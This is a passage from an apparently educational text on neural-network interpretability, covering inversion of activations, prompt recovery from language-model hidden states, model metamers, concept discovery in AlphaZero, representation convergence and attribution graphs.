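Inverting part of a layer can also show how much of the image its nodes use. Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted only the central 5 × 5 positions of each layer, and the part of the image they recovered was sometimes much smaller than the receptive field.

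### Diffusion, sound and world models

A diffusion model can serve as a decoder if it receives the activations as an extra input during training. It then produces one image that fits the activations rather than the average of all the images that fit. In the example with two kinds of training image, it would output 3 and 7 about half the time and 1 and 9 the other half. Each picture is sharp, but about half are wrong, and a single picture has no blur to show where the decoder was unsure. Running the decoder several times with different starting noise reveals the uncertain parts, because they differ between pictures.

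Averaging can cancel a sound out, not just blur it. If two recordings of the same tone differ only in timing, one may have the values 1, −1, 1, −1 where the other has −1, 1, −1, 1, and their average is silence. One way to avoid this is to have the decoder predict a spectrogram, which shows how strong each pitch is at each moment but not the exact timing of the waves. A second model then turns the spectrogram into sound. The result may sound natural, but the second model supplies the fine timing, so that timing is not evidence about the original activations.

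Decoders are also useful with learned world models, networks that predict how a scene will change, for example after a robot moves its arm. Many of these models predict a list of activations instead of an image, and a decoder turns the list into a picture people can inspect. If the picture shows a cup still standing, the model may have predicted that, or the decoder may have drawn an upright cup because most cups in its training data were upright. Testing the decoder first on activations from real frames with fallen cups, where the right picture is known, helps to tell these cases apart.

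### Recovering text

Text has one advantage for inversion because tokens are discrete. If an estimate lands near the right token, the program can recover that token exactly by picking the nearest one, whereas a slightly wrong pixel stays wrong.

Search tools often store a whole passage as a single list of numbers, called an embedding, to find passages with similar meanings. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues showed how to recover text from such embeddings. A trained model guesses the text, then repeatedly revises it to bring the guess's embedding closer to the stored one (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*). The recovered text is usually approximate.

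In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues make a stronger claim about the hidden states (the residual stream at each position) of language models such as GPT-2 and Llama. They argue that these models are almost certainly injective, meaning that two different prompts never produce exactly the same state at the last token. If so, that state alone is enough in principle to identify the whole prompt.

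In their proof, they take two different prompts and consider which weights would make the model give both the same last state. Let h be the squared distance between the two states, so that h = 0 means a collision. The components of these models are analytic functions, which are extremely smooth, so h is analytic too. A blog post also called *Language models are injective and hence invertible* explains that such a function is zero almost nowhere unless it is zero everywhere. For example, with a single weight w, (w − 2)² is zero only at w = 2, and a weight drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being exactly 2.

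To finish the proof, we need only one setting of the weights that separates the prompts, since that shows h isn't zero everywhere. If the prompts differ in their last token, the weights can pass that token's embedding through. If they differ earlier, an attention head can copy the token at the first difference to the last position. A model with random starting weights therefore has no collisions. Gradient descent doesn't introduce any, because each step can stretch or bend the space of possible weights but can't flatten it onto the thin set where collisions occur.

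The argument fails for a ReLU, because a ReLU is zero over a whole range of inputs without being zero everywhere. This is why the pixels 3 and 7 looked the same as 5 and 5. Most recent language models use smooth functions instead.

Nikolaou and colleagues recover a prompt with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the model and its states at every position in one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It keeps that token and does the same for the next position. A ten-token GPT-2 prompt takes at most 502,570 trials, whereas trying whole prompts could take about 10⁴⁷. The algorithm also uses the gradient to choose which tokens to try first.

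In tests on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SIPIT recovered every token and took 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took over an hour. On versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with weights rounded to four bits, SIPIT recovered all 50 test prompts after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token. The researchers also compared every pair among 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model. The closest pair in the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.001 apart, a thousand times the threshold for a collision.

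Other researchers' results support this. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no collisions in Llama 3 or Qwen models, even after rounding the activations to eight bits. When Słowikowski and Majewski ran SIPIT on 100 other GPT-2 prompts, it recovered all of them. Their own method adjusts a continuous embedding and picks a real token only at the end. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% when it could take more steps and test up to 10,000 candidate tokens per position. Since 10,000 tokens is a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, the method can come fairly close to trying everything at that setting. Most of its mistakes were on common function words.

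The claim is best read narrowly, however, because the proof treats activations as exact real numbers. Real transformers work with a finite number of bits, as Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues point out in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers in its last state, or 65,536 bits if each number has 16. Each token requires about 17 bits, so there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states. Some prompts must therefore share a state, so the last state can't identify every prompt. Nearly all possible prompts of this length are gibberish, but the model accepts prompts more than thirty times as long. SIPIT avoids the problem because it has a separate state for each token.

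Nobody has shown an efficient way to recover a prompt from the last state alone, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave that to future work. Injectivity also doesn't make the information easy to read. Their result still matters to anyone who records nodes, because a file with the states at every position is in effect a copy of the user's text. They argue that such a file should have the same legal protection as the text.

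### Detail that the decoder made up

A decoder fills in whatever the activations leave out, based on what it has learned about typical images or sentences. Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained decoders on older descriptions of images, such as HOG, which summarises the directions of edges in each small area. They computed HOG from greyscale images, so it contained no colour, yet the decoder produced green grass and blue skies. The colours were often right, though some areas stayed grey and the colour was occasionally wrong. When they gave their AlexNet decoders random activations, the decoders for the fully connected layers still produced somewhat realistic images. A realistic reconstruction is therefore not evidence that the activations contained what it shows.

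The same problem occurs with text. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) guess a prompt from a language model's reply, using a second model that predicts text backwards. They trained this second model from scratch on text generated by the target language model, because a model already trained on ordinary text could produce a likely prompt from patterns in its training data instead of inverting the target model. But they then fine-tuned it on prompts from ordinary datasets, from which it may have learned some of the same patterns.

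You can check a reconstruction by running it through the original network and comparing its activations with the saved ones. If they differ, the reconstruction is wrong, but it may still be wrong if they match, since the pixels 5 and 5 give the same values as 3 and 7 when there is no third node. The check is much stronger for text when the states at every position are available, because different prompts should give different states. In the GPT-2 experiments by Słowikowski and Majewski, the total mismatch stayed around 10⁻¹¹ for correct prompts and jumped at the first wrong token. By the end of the prompt, the gap between correct and wrong prompts was about ten orders of magnitude, so the program could detect its mistakes without seeing the original text. A prompt guessed from a reply is harder to check, because many prompts can lead to similar replies.

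Producing several reconstructions from the same activations also helps. Any detail that varies between them isn't determined by the activations, but a detail that stays the same may still come from the decoder's training. For example, a decoder trained on thousands of pictures of lawns will make grass green every time, even if the activations carry no information about its color.

Unusual inputs expose this kind of guess better than ordinary ones. The blue apple is one example. Nikolaou and colleagues did something similar by making a tenth of their test prompts random strings of tokens, which knowledge of English doesn't help to predict. If a decoder gets ordinary inputs right but turns unusual ones into ordinary ones, the detail is probably coming from its own knowledge.

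A researcher can also measure how well the decoder does without the signal by training a second copy on the same images with the activations shuffled, so that each image is paired with the activations of a different one. The second copy can learn what images are generally like but nothing about any particular image. If it predicts the colour of the top of the picture about as well as the first decoder, the blue skies are no evidence that the layer registers colour.

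## Why a higher-level node cannot be read on its own

Inversion works best near the input, and it requires either the network or a decoder trained on its activations. Suppose a researcher has only a file of activations from the middle of a network, without the weights or the inputs. If a two-node layer has the values (1, 0) for one input, the researcher can't tell from those numbers what the 1 stands for.

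### Same outputs, different activations

Take a small network that compares two pixels. Its hidden layer, the one between the input and the output, has two nodes:

h₁ = ReLU(left − right)
h₂ = ReLU(right − left)

The output is 2h₁ + 5h₂. If the left pixel has a brightness of 3 and the right pixel 2, the activations are (1, 0) and the output is 2.

Swapping the two nodes, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, gives a network in which the first node computes right minus left, the second computes left minus right, and the output is 5h₁ + 2h₂. The same picture now gives (0, 1), and the output is still 2. The two networks give the same output for every picture. But in the original network (1, 0) means that the left pixel is brighter, while in the swapped network it means that the right pixel is brighter.

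Ten nodes can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders, and 512 nodes in about 10¹¹⁶⁶, all of which give the same network outputs. Training starts from random weights, so the resulting order is largely a matter of chance. If a team trains the same design twice, node 7 will probably do something different each time.

The size of an activation is also arbitrary in a ReLU network. Multiplying a node's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its activation ten times as high on every input without changing the network's output. A value of 6 is therefore high or low only in comparison with the same node's values on other inputs.

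Layers without a nonlinear function allow many more changes. If h is the list of activations and W holds the next layer's weights, we can rotate both:

h′ = Rh and W′ = WRᵀ

Here R is a rotation and Rᵀ is the rotation that undoes it, so W′h′ = WRᵀRh = Wh. Suppose the activations are (1, 0) and the next node gives them weights of 2 and 5, for a total of 2. Rotating both by about 53 degrees turns the activations into (0.6, 0.8) and the weights into (−2.8, 4.6). The new total is 0.6 × (−2.8) + 0.8 × 4.6, which is again 2.

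Only one node was active before the rotation, and now both are. Looking at directions instead, as researchers do in the residual stream, has the same problem. The direction that was (1, 0) is now (0.6, 0.8), and nobody could tell from the numbers alone which to use. Rotations preserve the distances between activations, but someone could also stretch a linear layer along one axis and shrink the matching weights, which changes the distances too.

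All of this applies to the first layer as much as to the twentieth, but in the twentieth the researcher has to go further to find something with a known meaning. The incoming weights of a first-layer node attach to pixels, and each pixel has a fixed place in the picture, so anyone who looks at those weights can see, for example, that the node compares left with right. The incoming weights of a node in the twentieth layer attach to nodes in the nineteenth, and the researcher first has to find out what those respond to. The outputs also have known meanings, because people chose which one stands for "dog", so the nodes in the middle are the farthest from anything with a known meaning.

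### One response, many inputs

A researcher who has the whole network can avoid the relabelling problem by running inputs through the network and recording which ones produce a given response. But those inputs may have nothing in common that a person can see.

A screen can show yellow by mixing red and green light, and most people see it as the same as pure yellow light. Vision scientists use the term metamers for stimuli that differ physically but that people can't tell apart because they cause the same response at some stage of the sensory system. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, generated metamers for networks that recognise images and speech.

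Feather and colleagues recorded a network's activations for a photograph or sound at one stage, then searched from random noise for another input with nearly the same activations. They used the same search as inversion but left out the penalty on unnatural results, because they wanted to find out what the network treats as equivalent. Once the activations match at one stage, they match at all later stages, including the final answer, because each stage receives the same numbers, but they can still differ at earlier stages. The researchers kept a result only if the network put it in the same class as the original and its activations matched the original's far better than those of random pairs of natural inputs match each other, on three different measures.

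People then sorted the images into 16 categories, where guessing would give about 6% accuracy. The researchers tested ten vision networks, including the two that then ranked highest on a benchmark for predicting brain responses. Metamers from early stages looked much like the originals. Recognition fell at later stages and was close to chance at the latest ones, although the networks classified these metamers as accurately as they classified the photographs. Many of these late-stage metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers followed no reliable pattern. The results for speech were similar. Listeners heard a two-second clip and had to pick the word in the middle of it from a list of 793, and the metamers from late stages sounded like noise.

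Feather and colleagues found the same problem in networks trained without labels and in networks trained to rely less on texture, which ruled out training with labels and reliance on texture as explanations. Training on adversarial examples made the metamers clearly easier to recognise, but metamers from late stages were still harder to recognise than natural images. A smoothness penalty also helped, though less.

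Other networks also mostly failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of an ordinary ResNet-50. The researchers conclude that each network ignores some differences between inputs because its task requires it to, along with others that are specific to that network. A person reading a late layer therefore can't assume that the network groups inputs as people do, or even as a similar network does.

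Some of this many-to-one behaviour is desirable, because a node for dogs should have about the same value for a poodle and a beagle. Another fair objection is that cameras don't produce this kind of noise. If a late layer shows a certain pattern for every photograph of a dog and no other photograph, "dog" is a good description of that pattern on photographs. Metamers show that the description stops working outside the inputs someone has checked, which matters more for a monitor that an attacker might try to fool than for sorting holiday pictures.

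The matches in these experiments were very close but not exact. In language models, exact matches for a whole layer may not exist, since those models are almost certainly injective. But a single node must take the same value for many different texts. A value stored in 16 bits has at most 65,536 possibilities, while GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens, so each value would correspond to more than 10⁴² texts on average.

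### Concepts that people may not have

Even a node that groups ordinary inputs consistently may group them in a way people have no word for. In an opinion piece for Communications of the ACM, Robin K. Hill asks why anyone would expect a dog classifier to have a node for "wet nose". People may recognise dogs by their gait or the tilt of their heads without realising it. Western societies once explained personality by blood, bile and phlegm, and we would be astonished to find nodes for those. She concludes that the search for meaningful nodes is misguided.

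That claim is too strong for image classifiers, because researchers have found neurons in them for curves, snouts and floppy ears. But those networks learned from photographs that people had taken and labeled. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, is a better test because it learned by playing against itself, without any human games. It consists of a network that evaluates positions and suggests moves, and a search program that uses the network to explore how a game might continue.

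Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They took the continuation that AlphaZero preferred in a position and compared it with a worse one from the same search. They then looked for a direction v in one layer that was higher along the preferred continuation, by solving

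minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … so that v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the layer's activations on the better and worse continuations. The calculation uses no human labels. Minimising the sum of the weights leaves most of them at zero. For example, if the activations at one step are (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) on the better continuation and (0.6, 0.4, 0.7) on the worse one, a weight on the second node alone separates them.

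Many directions found in this way could be useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first kept a direction only if examples of it helped another AI system learn more quickly how to play the relevant positions. They then tested for novelty by comparing activations from AlphaZero's games with activations from grandmasters' games. In two of the last layers, the activations from AlphaZero's games spread over more dimensions than those from grandmasters' games, even though the board positions themselves spread over fewer. The researchers kept directions that relied on these extra dimensions.

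In one example, White's queen and rooks stand close to a weakened black king. AlphaZero retreats its queen so that it can move its pieces to the other side of the board, while most players would continue the attack with a rook capture. AlphaZero's plan is slow, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and say that such concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying them.

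Schut and colleagues therefore taught the concepts through examples. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried some positions, studied AlphaZero's moves and then tried more. All four improved. The researchers call the study preliminary, and with four people it is hard to tell whether they learned the concepts or just got used to the type of puzzle. If the result holds up, experts can learn to recognise what a direction stands for without being able to put it into words. A method that picks the best label from a fixed list would return the nearest familiar chess term rather than what the direction stands for.

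*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from AlphaZero's activations. But the network may not rely on a concept just because it can be recovered from a layer, and the layer can hold other things as well. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different chess network, a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. It detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but with only 50 to 65% in deeper ones. Guessing would give 50% for a concept that is present in half of all positions. The deeper layers may have dropped these concepts, or may hold them in a form that the test couldn't detect.

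A 2024 experiment ran into the same difficulty while looking for plans. The hypothesis was that a network that considers future states might store them in the same format as the current state. If so, a decoder that can rebuild the input from an early layer should also work on later layers, and its pictures should show the states the network is considering.

The first test used the Game of Life, in which simple rules determine which cells on a grid live or die at each step. A network was given a starting grid and had to predict how many cells would be alive a few steps later. The decoder learned to rebuild only the starting grid, while a second network pushed it towards realistic grids. The decoder was never given the correct grids for later steps, but when the experimenters applied it to the network's later activations, it produced grids that resembled the true ones. Average correlations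 were between 0.73 and 0.93, depending on the set-up. The experimenters had also trained the network to count the cells in the starting grid, which made the test easier by encouraging the network to use one format throughout.

The second test used an AlphaZero chess network. The decoder learned to rebuild the current position from the first layer and the position after the chosen move from the last. From the layers in between, it mostly produced the current position with pieces added or removed, apparently at random. A few layers gave legal queen moves, but not consistently. The network may not have been planning, which is plausible because AlphaZero has a separate search program for that. Or it may have been planning in terms such as "attack the kingside", which don't correspond to any one board. The experimenters thought the second explanation likely, but the result is consistent with both.

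### Describing a state by the input that would make it correct

Hinton, Osindero and Teh proposed one way to describe such activity without labels in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (2006). In the section "Looking into the Mind of a Neural Network", they suggest that a high-level state stands for whatever the outside world would have to be like for that state to be a correct perception. People describe their own experiences this way. Someone with a migraine might say there is a bright zigzag at the edge of the room. Other people can't see the zigzag or inspect the brain state, but they understand what the room would have to contain for the perception to be correct.

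Hinton and colleagues could show such a world because they had built a network that also runs downwards. It learned from images of handwritten digits. According to the University of Toronto's *Explanation of the digit movies*, it has 784 pixels at the bottom, then two layers of 500 nodes, and 2,000 nodes at the top. Ten more nodes, one for each digit, connect to the top layer. The nodes are either on or off, and the network generates an image as follows:

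1. Switch on the label node for one digit, such as 7, and keep it on.
2. Update the 2,000 top nodes from the upper 500 nodes and the label, then update the 500 from the top nodes, and repeat this many times until typical patterns for a 7 appear.
3. Run downwards once. Each node adds up the weights from the active nodes above it, plus its bias, and switches on with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is that sum. If s is 2, for example, the probability is 88%. At the bottom, the same calculation gives each pixel's brightness.

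In another demonstration, they fed in a random image, fixed the label and ran the network downwards after every 20 updates to see how the top layers' state was changing. They say their use of the word "mind" here "is not intended to be metaphorical".

This answer deals well with relabelling, because swapping two nodes along with their upward and downward weights changes how the state is written but not the images it produces. It also doesn't need a name for what it shows, since a picture can show a shape halfway between a 4 and a 9. The AlphaZero study similarly showed grandmasters positions that exemplified a concept instead of describing the concept.

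Running the network downwards is still a way to read a whole layer, not a single node. A researcher could switch off one of the 500 nodes and run downwards again to see what it contributes, but the change in the picture would depend on which other nodes were on, so a single node has no picture of its own.

Most networks also have no downward weights. A researcher can search for an input that produces the same state, but the search may return noise, as it does with metamers. Training a separate decoder avoids the noise but adds details that don't come from the state. Hinton's network has a milder version of this problem, since the digits it produces are convincing partly because it has learned what digits usually look like. It also handled only small images of digits, in which a pixel's brightness can stand for a probability. Hinton and colleagues say that treating brightness this way doesn't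 suit natural images.

### How much the structure settles by itself

The rotation argument is weakened by the fact that most neurons apply a nonlinear function. A ReLU turns the values (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the values by 90 degrees, they become (1, 1), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The next layer then receives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0), so the rotation changes what the network does. A general ReLU layer allows reordering and rescaling but not arbitrary rotation, which makes its neurons special directions. This fits the finding that AlexNet's neurons match human concepts much better than rotated axes do. But the nonlinearity only determines which quantities are natural units. A natural unit can still stand for either of two things, as the swapped network with two pixels shows.

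A stronger objection is that the pattern of relations between activations may fix their meaning. Suppose two maps show the same three towns, but only one map has names. If the towns are 3, 4 and 5 km apart, only one way of matching them fits the distances, so a reader can copy the names across. If every pair is 5 km apart, all six ways of matching them fit equally well. The activations for a million texts form a far more irregular shape than three towns, so there may be only one good way to match one model's activations to another's.

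Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tested this on embeddings of whole passages of text. When two models have different underlying designs, their embeddings of the same passage have a cosine similarity of about 0, as if they had nothing to do with each other. The researchers gave their program, vec2vec, a million embeddings from each model, all of different passages, so it never saw the same text in both. It had to learn a translation that met several conditions:

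- A second network, trained to spot translated embeddings, can't tell them from real ones.
- Translating an embedding to the other model and back returns something close to the original.
- Passages that are similar before translation are similar afterwards.

Between models with different designs, a passage's translated embedding was closest to the correct one out of 8,192 in 82 to 100% of cases, compared with about 0.01% for guessing. For one pair of models, removing either of the last two conditions reduced the success rate from 91% to zero. With the best pairs, the researchers also extracted some information from as many as 80% of 50 company emails using only their embeddings, though GPT-4o judged whether the extraction had succeeded.

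So the researcher can sometimes learn something from the unlabelled file. But vec2vec needs a second model that the researcher can run on known texts, and it assumes that the embeddings come from text in a known language. The translations worked well on tweets but much less well on medical records, where the success rate between models of different designs ranged from 1 to 60%. With CLIP, a model trained partly on images, it ranged from 0 to 72%. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

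A very simple translation between two networks' spaces can work if there are matching pairs to learn it from. In *DuoJEPA* (2026), a single rotation with one change of scale matched about 77 to 80% of X-ray images with their written reports across two separately trained spaces, and 83 to 84% of satellite images. Without the rotation, matching was no better than chance. This is a practical case of h′ = Rh, except that the two versions came from training two networks separately.

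Researchers disagree about whether models in general come to share one structure. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that increasingly capable models converge on the same representation of the world, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. One common test counts how many of an item's nearest neighbours are the same in two models. Such scores can rise just because the networks are wider or have more layers to compare. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected for this and found little evidence that the overall structure converges, although the agreement about neighbours remained. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises the result as agreement on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are.

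In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that the correction itself may have removed the overall agreement, because it was based on the highest score across layers. They therefore regard the question as open. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that vision and language models seem to agree more as they become more capable, provided the captions are clean and informative. But they still agree much less than two models of the same kind do.

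Agreement between models also doesn't show what their shared structure represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that without some way to establish what an activation stands for, researchers may mistake a correlation for a representation. For example, two models might group pictures of cows together because they all contain cows or because they all contain grass, and comparing the models wouldn't show which.

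The objection is much weaker for single nodes. Matching without pairs works because a layer's activations have a complicated shape. A single node's values on a set of unknown inputs are just a column of numbers, and any other node with a similar spread of values would match it equally well.

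## Reading a higher-level node through the levels below it

A higher-level node's values are much easier to interpret once we know which lower-level nodes produced them. A researcher who has the weights can run one input, pick a node and list the nodes in the layer below that contributed most to its value, including those that lowered it. If the top-activating examples for those nodes make clear what each one responds to, the researcher can stop there. Otherwise, the researcher repeats the step from each unclear node until the parts make sense in terms of pixels or words.

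Tracing also avoids the relabelling problem. If two nodes swap places, their incoming weights move with them, so each node still traces back to the same pixels.

### Splitting a value into contributions

In a neuron's weighted sum, each product of a weight w and an activation a is one lower node's contribution:

c = w × a

For nodes that are further apart, the gradient takes the place of the weight. If A is the higher node's value and a is the lower node's value, then

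c = a × ∂A/∂a

Between neighbouring layers, the two formulas agree as long as the higher node is active. As with activation maximization, it is safer to use the weighted sum from before the ReLU.

The gradient alone doesn't show which input was responsible for a node's output. *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks* (Landecker, Thomure and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with a sum of two inputs, each with a weight of 2. If the inputs are 3 and −1, the output is 6 − 2 = 4, and if their values are swapped, it is −2 + 6 = 4. The gradient is 2 for both inputs in both cases, but the contributions (each input times its weight) show which input made the output positive.

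A two-layer example shows how to continue the trace. Three lower nodes compare neighbouring pixels, and a higher node A combines them:

h₁ = ReLU(left − middle)
h₂ = ReLU(right − middle)
h₃ = ReLU(left − right)
A = ReLU(h₁ + 2h₂ − h₃ − 1)

If the pixels have a brightness of 8, 2 and 5, the lower nodes have the values 6, 3 and 3. Their contributions to A are 6, 6 and −3. Each of these splits further into contributions from the pixels:

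| Path | Left pixel | Middle pixel | Right pixel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through h₁ | 8 | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| Through h₂ | 0 | −4 | 10 | 6 |
| Through h₃ | −8 | 0 | 5 | −3 |
| All paths | 0 | −6 | 15 | 9 |

Adding the bias of −1 gives A's value, 8. The positive contributions come from two nodes that are active when the middle pixel is darker than a neighbour, so on this picture A responds to a dark spot between brighter ones.

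The bottom row alone would be misleading. It gives the left pixel a contribution of 0, but setting that pixel to 0 drops A from 8 to 5, because h₁ and h₃ both fall to zero. The left pixel raises A through h₁ and lowers it through h₃, and these effects cancel for small changes but not for large ones. With the pixel at 0, all of A's value comes through h₂, so the explanation for the first picture no longer applies.

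### Windows above wheels

The weights can also help in reading a higher-level node, as with the car detector that Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1. It sits somewhat past the middle of the network and takes its input from window and wheel detectors in the previous layer. A reader's summary, *Zoom In An Introduction to Circuits*, also lists a detector for the car's body.

In a convolutional network, a small grid of weights connects an earlier channel to a later one, with one weight for each relative position. The earlier channel's pattern raises the later node's value when it appears where the weight is positive, and lowers it where the weight is negative. The car detector responds to windows at the top of its patch and wheels at the bottom.

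Suppose, with made-up numbers, that windows have a weight of 2 at the top and −1 at the bottom, and wheels have the reverse. A car with both parts in place scores 2 + 2 = 4. The same car upside down scores −1 − 1 = −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. If both parts had a weight of 2 everywhere, the node would respond equally to a car and to a pile of car parts. A bicycle leaning against a house also has windows above wheels, which may be one reason the detector also needs the car's body.

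Negative weights play a similar role in detecting dogs. Over three layers, InceptionV1 has separate neurons for heads facing left and heads facing right, and each group inhibits the other. Later neurons take positive input from both groups, so they respond to a head facing either way. Someone who looked only at one of these later neurons would conclude that direction makes no difference to the network, although the layers below it distinguish the two directions.

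Olah and colleagues also tested their account of the curve detectors by using it to set all the weights by hand. The hand-built neurons behaved much like the originals. This is strong evidence for their account, because a mistaken one would probably have produced neurons that responded to something else.

Weights have an advantage over contributions because they are the same for every input. But as Olah points out in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a weight is meaningless unless you know what the neurons it connects respond to. Polysemantic neurons make weights much harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

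### Tracing all the way to the pixels

Reading circuits by hand takes a great deal of time, and Landecker and colleagues had already automated part of the work in 2013 with a method they call contribution propagation. It starts at the network's final classification and works down one layer at a time. A node's contribution to the classification is

C(node) = sum over the nodes it feeds into of (its share of that node) × C(that node)

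The shares of any one higher node lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If a lower node supplies half of a higher node that contributed 6 and a quarter of another that contributed −2, the lower node's contribution is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5.

Their network has two types of node. One type outputs its largest input, so that input gets the whole share. The other has a high value when its inputs match a stored pattern, and inputs that match more closely get larger shares.

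As a test, they trained the network on 20 images to distinguish an L from an inverted L, then showed it pictures with nine shapes, including one of each. The method assigned positive contributions to the pixels around the L and negative ones to those around the inverted L. The right answer was obvious, so the test is a good check that the method works but provides little evidence about harder cases.

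The method's weakness is that shares can't be negative. Suppose one input matches its part of the pattern exactly and another is off by 1. With the usual setting for the first layer, the first input gets a 73% share and the second gets 27%, even though the second lowered the node's value.

A later method, layer-wise relevance propagation, allows negative shares by dividing each contribution by the sum of all contributions. But the shares become very large when contributions nearly cancel. If a node receives 10 and −9, the sum is 1, so the method passes down ten times the node's score to one input and minus nine times to the other. Researchers have devised variants that limit this growth.

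### Separating a node's meanings by what drives them

Contributions can also help with polysemantic neurons. Suppose a neuron has a value of 6 on two photographs. In the first, 5 comes from a node for fur and 1 from a node for straight lines. In the second, all 6 comes from the node for straight lines. The contributions, (5, 1) and (0, 6), differ even though the neuron's value is the same.

In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) use such lists to split a neuron into several "virtual" neurons. For each of the 100 images that activate the neuron most, they list gradient times activation for every node in the layer below. A clustering program then sorts the 100 lists into a chosen number of groups, usually two. A new image goes to the group whose average list is closest to its own.

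They applied this to the second-to-last layer of three ResNets. One neuron in ResNet-50 responded to lipstick and wild boar, and another to printed letters and orcas. Most neurons did not need splitting. Based on the CLIP similarity of their top images, only a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in that layer separated into clearly different groups.

Grouping images by contributions to the neuron gave more distinct sets than grouping them by all the activations in the neuron's own layer. This held in all three networks, again measured with CLIP. The layer's activations also reflect things unrelated to the neuron. For example, neuron 1028 responds to vegetation on the horizon. If the picture also contains a boat or an aeroplane, the layer's activations change a lot, but the contributions to neuron 1028 change much less. Dreyer and colleagues didn't test the method with people.

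In their most interesting case, CLIP and the contributions group the images differently. Neuron 271 seems to respond to triangular shapes, such as the sails of toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separates the windmills from the dogs because they look different, but their contributions are similar. This suggests that the neuron has one meaning that people would easily mistake for two. The same comparison would be a good test of whether the cat and car neuron responds to V shapes. If it does, cats and cars should activate it through the same lower nodes.

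The method returns as many groups as the researcher asks for, so a neuron with three meanings gets only two groups if the researcher asks for two and no one notices the third meaning. It also uses only the strongest activations and only the nodes one layer down, which may be polysemantic themselves.

Reading a node through the levels below it can also miss what the node is for. The Titanic neuron that Cammarata describes seemed to have some unrelated functions, but many of these turned out to be cases where the next word was "boat". His tool missed this because it only analyzed the text before the neuron became active.

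### Attribution graphs

In language models, Anthropic researchers have avoided polysemantic neurons by tracing learned features instead. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder predicts the output of a block of neurons from its input, so its features can replace the neurons. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can add to the output of that layer's block and every later one.

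A replacement model uses these features in place of all the neurons and keeps the original attention heads. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer test model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token. Its replacement model predicted the same next token as the original in about half of the test cases, which included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with a probability of 80% or less.

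Half is too low for a reliable explanation, so Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. Wherever its output differs from the original's, they add an error node containing the difference. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much each head takes from each token, and the scaling factors it applies to the residual stream. These corrections guarantee that the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence that the features are right.

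With these parts fixed, the contribution of one feature to another is again activation times weight:

A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

Here w(s → t) sums all the direct routes from feature s to feature t, including those through attention heads. A feature's incoming contributions add up to its value before the threshold is applied, as they did in the three-pixel example, apart from the bias. The attribution graph is the network of all these contributions for one output token. Even a short prompt can produce millions of contributions.

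A pruning program therefore keeps only the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output. To measure influence, it takes the absolute value of each contribution and scales the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1. It then multiplies these shares along each path to the output and adds up the products. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes accounted for 87% of the inputs to the important nodes, one of 55 nodes for 70%, and one of 27 nodes for 58%.

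### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The model completes one of the prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It could have done this in two steps, by identifying the state as Texas and then recalling its capital, or it could have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

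The researchers interpreted each feature by looking at text that activated it, then grouped similar features by hand. In the graph, "Dallas" features contribute to "Texas" features, and the word "capital" contributes to features for saying the name of a capital. Both lead to features for saying "Austin". The "Dallas" features also connect directly to the "Austin" features, so the model seems to use the two-step route and the shortcut together.

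They then suppressed the "Dallas" features in the original model. The "Texas" features weakened, the features for saying a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they instead replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

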